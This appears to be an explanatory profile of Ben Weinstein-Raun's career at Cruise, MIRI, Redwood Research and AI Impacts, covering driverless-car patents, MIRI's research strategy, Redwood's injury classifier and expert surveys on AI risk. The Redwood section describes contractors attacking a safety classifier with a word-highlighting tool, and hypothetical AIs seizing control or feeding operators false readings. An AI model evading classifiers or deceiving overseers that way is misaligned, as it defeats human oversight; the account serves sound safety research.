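# Ben Weinstein-Raun: a career in software engineering and AI safety research

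## Who is Ben Weinstein-Raun, and how did the move from self-driving cars to AI safety come about?

Ben Weinstein-Raun is a software engineer and researcher. He spent two years at the driverless-car company Cruise Automation and had joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by September 2018. He has also worked at Redwood Research, where a team trained a model to catch descriptions of injuries, and at SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. His most recent roles are acting director of AI Impacts and senior researcher at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI hacking and whether people can keep control of advanced models.

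MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, runs experiments on AI safety. AI Impacts is a research group best known for asking AI researchers to forecast the future of their field. Much of the work at MIRI and Redwood concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

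In its staff biography, Palisade Research gives Weinstein-Raun's title at Cruise, MIRI, Redwood and SecureDNA as member of the technical staff. Technology companies use that title for people who do engineering, research or both, so it doesn't show which kind of work Weinstein-Raun did. More specific information is available for at least Cruise and MIRI.

### Cruise Automation

Most public information about Weinstein-Raun's early career comes from *Summer MIRI Updates* (MIRI, 2018), which introduced him as a new hire. He has a BS from Virginia Tech, where he studied computer engineering, and he helped found Hacksburg, a hackerspace (a shared, community-run technology workshop) in Blacksburg. Hacksburg finished a crowdfunding campaign and moved into the university's research park in February 2014, according to the Virginia Tech Corporate Research Center's *Hacksburg* (2014). He later worked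 on the automated genomics lab at Counsyl, a genetic-testing company, and then joined Cruise as a software engineer on the planning and prediction teams.

Those two teams handle the middle stages of a driverless car's software. First, sensors and the programs that interpret their data identify what is around the car, such as a cyclist and a parked van. Prediction software then estimates where everything that moves will be over the next few seconds. A cyclist coming up behind the van might stop or swing out around it, so a useful prediction includes several possible paths and the probability of each. Planning software uses these predictions to choose the car's own path. Waymo, a competitor of Cruise, has a patent abstract on IPqwery that describes a repeated process in which a machine-learning model produces a probability distribution for an object's trajectory in each short slice of time,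 and the planner updates the car's trajectory in response.

One engineer might work on both because the car's choice of route depends on the predictions. If the predictions are too broad, nearly every route crosses somebody's possible path and the car doesn't move. If they are too narrow, the car pulls into a gap that is about to close. Cruise was still working on this problem while testing its cars with people on board. According to GM's *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018), each test car carried two trained people, one in the driver's seat and one beside it.

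The most concrete record of these years is a set of patents. Trea's patent database page, *Benjamin Weinstein-Raun*, lists six US grants, all in the name of a General Motors subsidiary. They cover four inventions, as three of the grants are for the one on sensors.

| Invention | US patent and date of grant | First-listed inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling articulating sensors | 10,706,724 (July 2020); 11,380,204 (July 2022); 11,900,814 (February 2024) | Elliot Branson |
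| Unprotected maneuver mitigation | 10,688,991 (June 2020) | Eric Lujan |
| Operations with automated assistance | 10,732,625 (August 2020) | Benjamin Weinstein-Raun |
| Maneuver-based interaction system | 11,112,795 (September 2021) | Nathan Mandi |

Weinstein-Raun worked with others on most of these inventions. Patent Leaderboard's *Benjamin Earle Weinstein-Raun* lists Branson and Lujan as co-inventors of the articulating sensors, which can move on their mounts. Patent Leaderboard also lists Mandi and Gabriel Warshauer-Baker for the interaction system, and its *Issued Patents 2020* lists Lujan again for unprotected maneuvers.

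The automated-assistance patent, which lists Weinstein-Raun's name first, concerns a car that gets stuck. If a delivery truck blocks the lane and the only way around it crosses a solid line, for example, the planner may find no path it is allowed to take. An earlier GM application, *Expert Mode for Vehicles* (Rust, 2017), starts with the same problem. Its system first determines that the car needs assistance to keep moving. A person at a remote desk is the obvious source of help, but *Autonomous vehicle operations with automated assistance* (2019), a Chinese application with the same title and owner as the US patent, lists problems with this approach. Messages arrive late, and the connection may be unreliable or drop. A bad connection can leave the car waiting in traffic. As the title suggests, the remedy is to automate at least some of the help, so that fewer of these situations depend on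 the connection.

An unprotected maneuver is one the car must make without a signal that holds back other traffic, such as a left turn across oncoming cars on an ordinary green light. To plan one, the car has to predict whether a gap will still be there when it arrives. Gulzar's *Navigating roundabouts and unprotected turns in autonomous driving*, which comes from outside Cruise, describes one way to do this. The software first uses the lanes and stop lines on a detailed map to discard vehicles that don't matter to the decision. It then estimates whether any of the remaining vehicles will collide with the car's planned trajectory, and outputs a decision to yield or go. On real driving data, the method successfully handled 87% of the places where it might have to yield, which is respectable for a research project but far too low for a taxi. GM's patent uses the name "mitigation", so it is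 about reducing the trouble such maneuvers cause, and its method may differ from Gulzar's.

Trea also lists ten published applications, some of them earlier stages of the same grants. They add three subjects: path planning, getting around stationary vehicles, and one titled "Active traffic participant", where Weinstein-Raun is again named first. All of this fits the job that MIRI described, but it is weaker evidence about who did what, because a patent names the people who contributed to an invention without showing how much each contributed. Companies also patent many ideas that never reach a vehicle.

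Weinstein-Raun later wrote that he should probably have stayed at Cruise another year before "shifting into direct work", which means working on a problem oneself rather than building up skills or earning money to donate. He wrote that his two years there often felt like "the most important thus far for my personal growth". He posted the comment under the name bwr on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, in reply to someone's account of working at Aurora, another self-driving company. The comment was about timing and what a young engineer learns at a startup, and he expressed no regret in it about going into AI safety.

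### Joining MIRI

In 2018 MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran a series of invitation-only workshops for people with strong engineering backgrounds, partly to find staff. Weinstein-Raun attended one, and MIRI says this eventually led to his hiring. On 1 September 2018 MIRI announced him and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer who had worked at PayPal, as two new full-time research staff. MIRI's *September 2018 Newsletter* (2018) repeated the news in a line. Neither announcement gave a start date or listed their duties.

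MIRI had been looking for programmers for more than a year, though the work it wanted them to do seems to have changed. MIRI's *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* (2017) described familiar machine learning work: reproducing recent papers, implementing variations, and building quick prototypes of alignment ideas. By December 2017 the institute was putting less weight on interns and more on full-time engineers. Nate Soares, the executive director, explained what the engineers were for in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), dated 22 November, about twelve weeks after the hiring notice.

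Until then MIRI had mostly done mathematics. It wanted to clear up basic confusions about what it means for a machine to reason or to have a goal. Soares called this "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old, or the best mathematician of 1700, gets confused when subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn the concepts that resolve the puzzle. Soares thought "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task were still as poorly understood as infinity was before those concepts existed.

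The new programme tackled the same confusions by writing software. Its most ambitious strand looked for a replacement for gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a model a little at a time until its outputs improve, producing a system that works without anybody knowing quite how. MIRI hoped for an equally general foundation that people could understand and steer from the start. Another strand looked for pieces of cognition that people could understand as cognition, and another put deeper alignment problems into working code than anyone had tried before. Staff wrote much of this in Haskell, a programming language with strict rules about what kind of data each part of a program may handle, and they often thought about the code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind such rules. Soares acknowledged that none of this work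 would soon perform practical tasks such as sorting cat pictures.

For this, MIRI wanted people who "natively think in math or code", at "high-end Google programmer levels of capability". It did not ask for a doctorate, a machine-learning background or previous research. An engineer from a self-driving company fits that description well enough. Soares also warned that MIRI was "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job". In its fundraising post that November, MIRI (2018) reported that it was up two research staff towards a goal of ten for 2018 and 2019, which it called ambitious but doable.

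### Research that stayed inside

The same update described MIRI's recent decision to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default." Results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

The main worry was that a real advance in understanding alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two comparisons to show why this is hard to foresee. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, which shows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and if alignment insights are like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can. Probability theory won't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If alignment insights are more like probability theory, publishing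 them could speed up the development of more powerful AI, and the link might only become visible years later.

MIRI also argued that researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. These researchers reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats. MIRI saw little point, too, in spending time polishing explanations of half-formed ideas.

Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and to judge recruits. Other researchers would no longer benefit from MIRI's ideas or be able to criticize them, and donors would have less information to base their decisions on. He hoped to offset some of the recruiting problem and worried little about slowing down outsiders, but he wrote that "the remaining costs will probably be paid in full."

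Another drawback, which he didn't list, is that engineers leave with little to show for their work. What Weinstein-Raun built at MIRI is not public. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists at least seven papers under *Benjamin Weinstein-Raun*, the earliest from 2022. The policy is a likely reason for the lack of earlier papers, though perhaps not the only one, because plenty of software work never leads to a paper.

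Soares described the programme's overall outcome in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), writing that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. This was partly because they thought they were moving too slowly for the time that remained before very capable AI. Soares could not say whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, reporting less concrete progress than expected, and announced that the institute was scaling the work back. Some staff still had hope for the theory. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because MIRI kept the technical details private.

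After several years of looking for another approach, MIRI largely turned to policy. In its 2024 strategy post, MIRI refers to 2017–2020 as the phase of its "engineering-heavy" research directions. Harlan Stewart (2024), a former AI Impacts researcher, wrote in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* that the new aim was to persuade policymakers and the public of an urgent need to shut down frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. Stewart also wrote of agreements between governments to hold that development back for a very long time. A technical governance team at MIRI now studies questions such as how countries could verify that others are keeping to a deal.

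In December 2020 MIRI reported that some of the people on the 2017 programme were leaving, some were trying to rescue it and others were moving to different experiments. It named nobody, so we can only guess which of those groups, if any, included Weinstein-Raun. Palisade's list of his employers appears to start with the most recent. If it does, he next worked at Redwood Research, where the team worked on language models trained by gradient descent, the method MIRI had hoped to replace.

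## What did the Redwood Research project on adversarial training try to do, and did it work?

Redwood's first research project tried to build a filter that would stop a story-writing language model from ever describing someone getting hurt. The filter missed very few injuries in ordinary text, and training it on its own mistakes roughly doubled the time people needed to find new ones. This fell well short of the goal, which Redwood acknowledged within months of announcing the result.

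*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Weinstein-Raun is the ninth of its twelve authors. The acknowledgments thank other people for proposing the project, reading drafts and helping with parts of it, but the paper has no breakdown of what each author did, so Weinstein-Raun's share is unknown. The Palisade Research staff biography doesn't include dates or duties for the Redwood job either.

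The first author, Daniel Ziegler, had worked on OpenAI's alignment team and led the adversarial training team at Redwood, according to AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an AI safety podcast interview. Another author, Buck Shlegeris, was now Redwood's chief technology officer. MIRI had earlier announced his hiring together with Weinstein-Raun's. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalled that the project began in mid-2021 with everyone at Redwood, perhaps six people, and grew for about six months before shrinking to four. The twelve authors probably spent very different amounts of time on it.

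### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Ziegler and colleagues use the term "high-stakes setting" for cases where a single bad action by an AI system could do irreversible damage. In this setting, the worst thing the system will ever do matters more than how often it is right, and that includes what it does in situations its developers never tested. Developers usually judge a model by how often it is right, which makes sense for a spam filter, where a mistake wastes a minute of somebody's time. But a system that takes a million actions a day and is right 99.99% of the time would still fail a hundred times a day.

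Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sat on Redwood's board, proposed the project. He was concerned about an AI that behaves well until it encounters a rare situation in which it could seize control from people. Ordinary testing might never produce that situation. In adversarial training, developers deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail, called adversarial examples, then add them to the training data and train the model again. If the dangerous situation is simulated, the failure does no harm. The method depends on people being able to recognise bad behaviour.

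Ziegler and colleagues used injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophes because a large team of non-experts could recognise a failure and small models could do the task acceptably well. They still needed a careful definition of injury. A continuation counted as injurious if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

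### How the filter worked

The system used two models, a generator and a classifier. The generator took three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. It was a version of GPT-Neo, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which the team had trained further on fan fiction. The classifier, which had 304 million parameters, scored each proposed sentence on how likely it was to describe an injury.

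If the score was above a set threshold, the system discarded the sentence and had the generator produce another. After a hundred failed attempts, it printed nothing. This procedure is called rejection sampling.

To train the first version of the classifier, the team needed many examples of injuries, which are fairly rare even in fan fiction. They used simple rules to find likely passages, such as searching for "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread". More than a hundred people helped label the results, though 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels.

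The team then added adversarial examples in stages. First, contractors wrote stories by hand that described an injury but got a low score. Next, the team used GPT-3, a larger language model, to produce more examples by paraphrasing. Finally, contractors got a tool that showed the classifier's score as they edited a story, highlighted the words that seemed to affect the score most, and suggested alternatives. The team trained a new classifier after each stage, which gave them four to compare.

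These attacks were harder to defend against than those in much earlier research, where an adversarial example was often a picture with a few pixels changed. Redwood's contractors could write almost anything, including sentences that the generator would never have produced. The team allowed this because they wanted a classifier that could cope with strange text, since a dangerous AI might behave very differently in the rare situation that matters.

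### What the threshold cost

The classifier's threshold sets the balance between safety and the quality of the text. A classifier that rejected everything would never let an injury through, but it would be useless for writing stories. Redwood set the threshold very low, so the system rejected any text that scored above about 0.2%. For example, a sentence in which a knight raises a sword might score 3%. The system would reject it even though nobody has been hurt yet, and the generator might then have the knight sit down by the fire instead.

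All four classifiers rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless continuations. Some prompts had no acceptable continuation. One classifier blocked everything the generator proposed after a recipe for a magic potion and after a janitor fired a paintball gun.

To test whether filtering made the text worse, the team showed people pairs of continuations, one filtered and one unfiltered, and asked which was better. A tie counted as half a win for each side, and if the filter rejected every continuation for a prompt, that counted as a loss for the filter. In its first blog post on the results, Redwood reported that people preferred the unfiltered text about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean that filtering did not lower quality.

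So the strict threshold barely reduced the quality of the stories, but stories are an easy case because there are many ways to continue one without hurting anybody. A medical assistant asked about a wound has to discuss the injury, and the same threshold might block all its answers. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that much of the reliability they achieved came from strict thresholds, which other tasks might not allow.

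### The numbers

The team tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets. Without a filter, 2,447 of the generator's continuations, or about 2.4%, described an injury.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) | Harmless continuations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 25.5% |
| With handwritten examples added | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) | 27.0% |
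| With paraphrases added | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted examples added | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) | 24.5% |

The estimated failure rate is the share of the system's outputs that would still contain an injury. The system keeps trying until a continuation passes, so a battle scene whose continuations pass only one time in ten still produces one output, the same as a picnic scene. To adjust for this, the team gave each accepted continuation a weight of one divided by the share of that prompt's continuations that passed, which is ten for the battle scene. They then divided the total weight of the accepted continuations that contained an injury by the total weight of all accepted continuations.

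Filtering cut the injury rate by a factor of several hundred to a thousand, even with the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training. On ordinary text, the four classifiers were indistinguishable. The final one caught a line about a dead character that the other three missed, but it missed a remark that a man hadn't looked so good last time, which the others caught.

A hundred thousand snippets is a small sample for failures this rare, which is why the intervals in the table are wide. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the real uncertainty was probably larger still. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a system that fails 3 times in every 100,000 outputs, a test of 1,000 outputs would show no failures 97% of the time, and even a test of 100,000 would show none about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence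 that a system fails less than once in a million outputs, a tester would need about three million outputs with no failures. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 examples cost about $10,000, so labelling three million would cost around $1 million.

This is why they also measured how long people took to break the classifiers on purpose. Contractors attacked the classifiers in random order over 14 days, clocking in and out, and other contractors checked that the submitted stories really described an injury. With the tool, the attackers took 13 minutes on average to find an adversarial example against the baseline classifier and 26 minutes against the final one. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

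Before that smaller experiment, Redwood's blog post had compared a tool-assisted search, at about $8 per failure, with random sampling, at about $10,000. A reader objected that people looking for failures without the tool would also do far better than random sampling, and the 20-minute figure shows that they did. The tool helped, but it explained only a small part of the thousandfold difference.

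### Was a doubling enough?

Later classifiers caught most of the attack examples that had fooled earlier ones, and examples that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too. Adversarial training therefore seems to have fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. It also did not visibly reduce performance on ordinary text.

But a filter that one person can defeat in 26 minutes is still far from one that never fails. Redwood would have had to double that time about twelve more times to make the same search take a working year of about 2,000 hours, and the later doublings would probably be harder than the first. Even a year would be little protection against an opponent that could run thousands of copies of itself.

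Many of the failures that contractors found were ambiguous, such as a hint that somebody had died the day before. Labellers disagreed about 10% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets. But the classifier could still miss unambiguous injuries. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

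On 17 September, a few months after the first announcement, Ziegler (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, reported that adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random text or eliminated flagrant failures. Ziegler wrote that the project had "produced much less alignment progress than we hoped". He also regretted that the first blog post had given a misleading impression of how much the team had accomplished, and Redwood added a correction at the top of that post.

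A follow-up test made the result look weaker. When the team set the threshold to 50%, so that a story counted as injurious only if the classifier rated that more likely than not, the classifier labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted examples harmless. People had labelled 79% of such examples in the training set injurious. The very strict threshold used earlier had hidden how little the classifier had learned from the attacks. The model was small, and about 6,000 adversarial examples were not enough to teach it to tell injurious stories from harmless ones.

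Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. A story edited word by word to lower a score often reads oddly, and a model can learn to flag odd prose without getting better at spotting injuries. More rounds of training might have helped, since contractors would have had to write more natural stories to get past the classifier. But the team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the final tool. It had also told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which favoured borderline injuries over flagrant ones.

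Ziegler's more fundamental complaint with the task was that the classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but that would show little about alignment, where the worry is that a capable system will understand what it is doing and do harm anyway. An AI would need a great deal of skill, for example, to break into its own data centre and feed false readings to the operators. Ziegler wanted future experiments to study failures that only a competent model could commit, because a model with the right incentives could simply not commit them.

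Ziegler thought the team's own mistakes could explain the poor result, so it isn't convincing evidence that adversarial training can't work. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, which let researchers try ideas much faster than they could with human contractors.

Shlegeris was harsher in the podcast, which Redwood Research published in January 2026. He said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and that the team should have begun with something it could finish in a month. He attributed part of the overselling to competition with Anthropic for staff, which had made Redwood feel it had to look strong, and he called that a mistake.

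AI companies now use trained classifiers to catch dangerous requests and answers in chatbots, a task similar to the one Redwood attempted before ChatGPT existed. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez whether the injury project had helped with Anthropic's version, known as constitutional classifiers, and learned that it had little or no influence. Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at Redwood, said developers now rely much more on language models, and less on contractors, to generate the attacks used in training. His impression was that Anthropic's classifiers seemed to work well without a tool as elaborate as Redwood's editing tool, but he said he wasn't sure and gave no failure rates. He still wanted somebody to build good monitors for flagrant safety violations by AI systems, including monitors that are hard to fool. The two recorded the conversation around mid-2025, so his impression doesn't cover the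 more capable models released since.

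## What part did Weinstein-Raun have in the AI Impacts surveys, and what did they find?

Weinstein-Raun and Katja Grace ran the 2022 edition of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Weinstein-Raun also worked on the analysis and co-wrote the paper on the 2023 edition. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast. In both years, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%, or 10% with one wording of the question.

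### Who did what

Weinstein-Raun's role in the 2022 survey is documented in more detail than his work at MIRI or Redwood. According to the contributions note in the original report, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Grace and Weinstein-Raun ran the survey, Zach Stein-Perlman and Weinstein-Raun analysed the data, and Stein-Perlman and Grace wrote the page. The report's suggested citation lists Weinstein-Raun second of three authors. The current version on the AI Impacts wiki adds John Salvatier to the analysts and lists Weinstein-Raun third of four authors, so the order of names is weak evidence of who did most.

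There is no such note for 2023. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), lists Weinstein-Raun fifth of seven authors. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. It lists him fourth of nine and marks him as one of five equal contributors. The preprint reported only the 2023 survey, while the journal version also reports the 2022 survey, and his work on that earlier survey may explain the change in how he is credited. Both versions give his affiliation as "Independent".

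In a December 2024 post on the AI Impacts blog, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Weinstein-Raun announced a new analysis of the 2023 survey data. The post credits the report and its code to Tom Adamczewski.

Palisade Research's undated staff biography lists Weinstein-Raun as acting director of AI Impacts, but no start date is public. In late November 2026, AI Impacts' own page listed Grace as lead researcher and two people in support roles, but not him. That could mean he no longer holds the post. But the page also left him off its list of past contributors, where someone who helped run a survey would belong, so it may be incomplete.

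### How three answers become a forecast

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They came from a random half of the authors, because another survey team had the other half. In 2023 the team invited everyone it could find who had published at any of six venues. It collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded so much more often than people offered nothing that the team offered the money to everyone.

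The survey takes about 16 minutes because each person gets a random selection of the questions. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, so surgery would count as automatable if machines could do it better and more cheaply, even if hospitals kept their surgeons.

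Half of the respondents get a fixed-probabilities version of these questions. It asks how many years it will take until the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The other half get a fixed-years version, which asks for the chance that the event happens within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, an old mistake that the team kept so that the surveys stayed comparable.)

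Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a graph of probability against time. The analysts fit a smooth curve to those points using a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. If the respondent gives probability *pᵢ* for time *tᵢ*, the analysts choose the curve *F* that makes the sum of (*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))² as small as possible. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve can match two of the points exactly but usually not all three.

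For each year, the aggregate forecast is the mean of the probabilities on all the respondents' curves.

Suppose two respondents, Mei and Omar, answer the FAOL question in 2023. Mei gives FAOL a 50% chance by 2033, and Omar gives it a 50% chance by 2073. The average of their forecasts reaches 50% in 2043.

| Chance of FAOL by | 2033 | 2043 | 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Omar | 2% | 10% | 50% |
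| Mean of Mei and Omar | 26% | 50% | about 75% |
| Ruth | 1% | 4% | 40% |
| Mean of all three | 18% | 35% | 63% |
| Median of all three | 2% | 10% | 50% |

With only two people, the median in any given year equals the mean, because there is no middle person. Adding Ruth, who is a little more sceptical than Omar, makes the two differ. The median is now Omar's figure, which reaches 50% in 2073. The mean reaches 50% well before that, because Mei's high numbers raise it. If Mei lowered her 2043 figure from 90% to 30%, the mean would drop by 20 points and the median wouldn't change.

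For distant dates, a minority who think the event may never happen can instead pull the mean down, even when most respondents consider the event nearly certain by then.

### The results

The figures below come from the two survey reports and the journal version, which recalculated the 2022 dates. In the original 2022 report, the date for an even chance of HLMI was 2059. Changes to the code and the data cleaning moved it to 2060.

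| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Respondents who put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
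| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5% | median 5% |
| Chance that failure to control AI causes it | median 10% | median 10% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | median 5% |

The even-odds date for HLMI moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved thirteen years, to 2047, in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider choice of venues in 2023 doesn't seem to explain the jump, because Grace and colleagues found that that year's respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample.

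Respondents were divided on whether HLMI would be good, and many had mixed views themselves. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Respondents agreed more about nearer dangers, with 86% saying the spread of false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

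In the extinction answers, catastrophe from losing control of AI got a higher median probability than catastrophe from AI in general. It can't be more likely, because losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap could be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to a known tendency to find a specific story more believable than a vague one. Chance was plausible with about 150 people in each group, but it is less plausible now because the same gap appeared in 2023, when 1,321 people answered one question and 661 the other.

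### Objections

About 85% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey did not take part. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. Scientific American made a broadly similar charge in its headline *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

The team had tried to prevent this by giving the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit at the questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than others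 did, so the lower response rate there would, if anything, make the forecast too late.

Grace adds a better argument in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and these respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction.

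This is good evidence that committed safety researchers aren't producing the result, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have said the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. A gap of nine or ten points is plausible. Still, more than 1,500 published AI researchers gave that answer, regardless of what the others would have said.

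**How the questions were worded.** This is a more serious objection to the dates. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, yet the dates at which HLMI and FAOL reach a 50% chance are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know the cause. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question follows several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The preprint also suggests that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may mistakenly forecast when employers will adopt the machines.

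Even for HLMI alone, the answers depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the date for a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. The team's policy is to ask both ways and weight the two equally. That is sensible when nobody knows which version is more accurate, but the 2047 estimate partly reflects that weighting.

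Wording might affect the extinction figures too. In a study by Karger and others that the paper discusses, college graduates gave probabilities of AI catastrophe almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Perhaps some AI researchers who write 5% mean a tiny fraction of one percent. Grace doubts it, because someone with such a small number in mind would more naturally round to 0% or 1%. She also points out that many respondents gave 10% or more, which would be strange if the 5% answers were all rounding errors.

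AI researchers can know how to train a model without knowing what the field will achieve in 2047. Grace and colleagues accept this, writing that the respondents disagree so widely that only a limited number can be close to the truth, though averaging many poor guesses can sometimes produce a decent one. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, don't always agree with the specialists. When Karger's team asked both groups in 2022 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

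Grace answers that governments have to bet on some view of the future anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She also thinks the survey refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which it does whether or not the forecasts are accurate. She is more cautious about what the worried respondents have in mind. The questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some of the written comments suggest that many people were thinking of disempowerment.

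### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the same 2023 answers and reached an even-odds date of 2073. Most of the difference arises because he treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combined them with equal weight.

His reason was that readers tend to remember one number, and he suspected they were picking the earlier one. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the preprint, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both.

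He also replaced the mean with the median, which made the forecast narrower. The original HLMI curve rises from 20% in 2031 to 80% in 2110, while his combined curve rises from 20% in 2048 to 80% in 2103. He had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability.

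In another change, Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves, which sometimes distorted people's answers, with more flexible curves that pass through all three answers. For example, one respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted gamma curve was 99.98%. The new curves barely changed the aggregate, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

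The most useful addition is a band that shows how much the respondents disagree. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the average that showed only how precisely the team had measured it, which a casual reader could easily have taken for agreement. In Adamczewski's version, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. With such wide disagreement, it is hard to attach much importance to whether the combined date is 2047 or 2073.

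His code is public, and AI Impacts plans to use it for future surveys. The older analysis depended on running pieces of code by hand in an order nobody had written down.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, get an AI to do it within a year. In the combined forecasts, all but six of the tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. (The preprint has "all but four" in one sentence and then lists six; the journal version corrects this.) At least one of the forecast dates can now be checked against what has happened.

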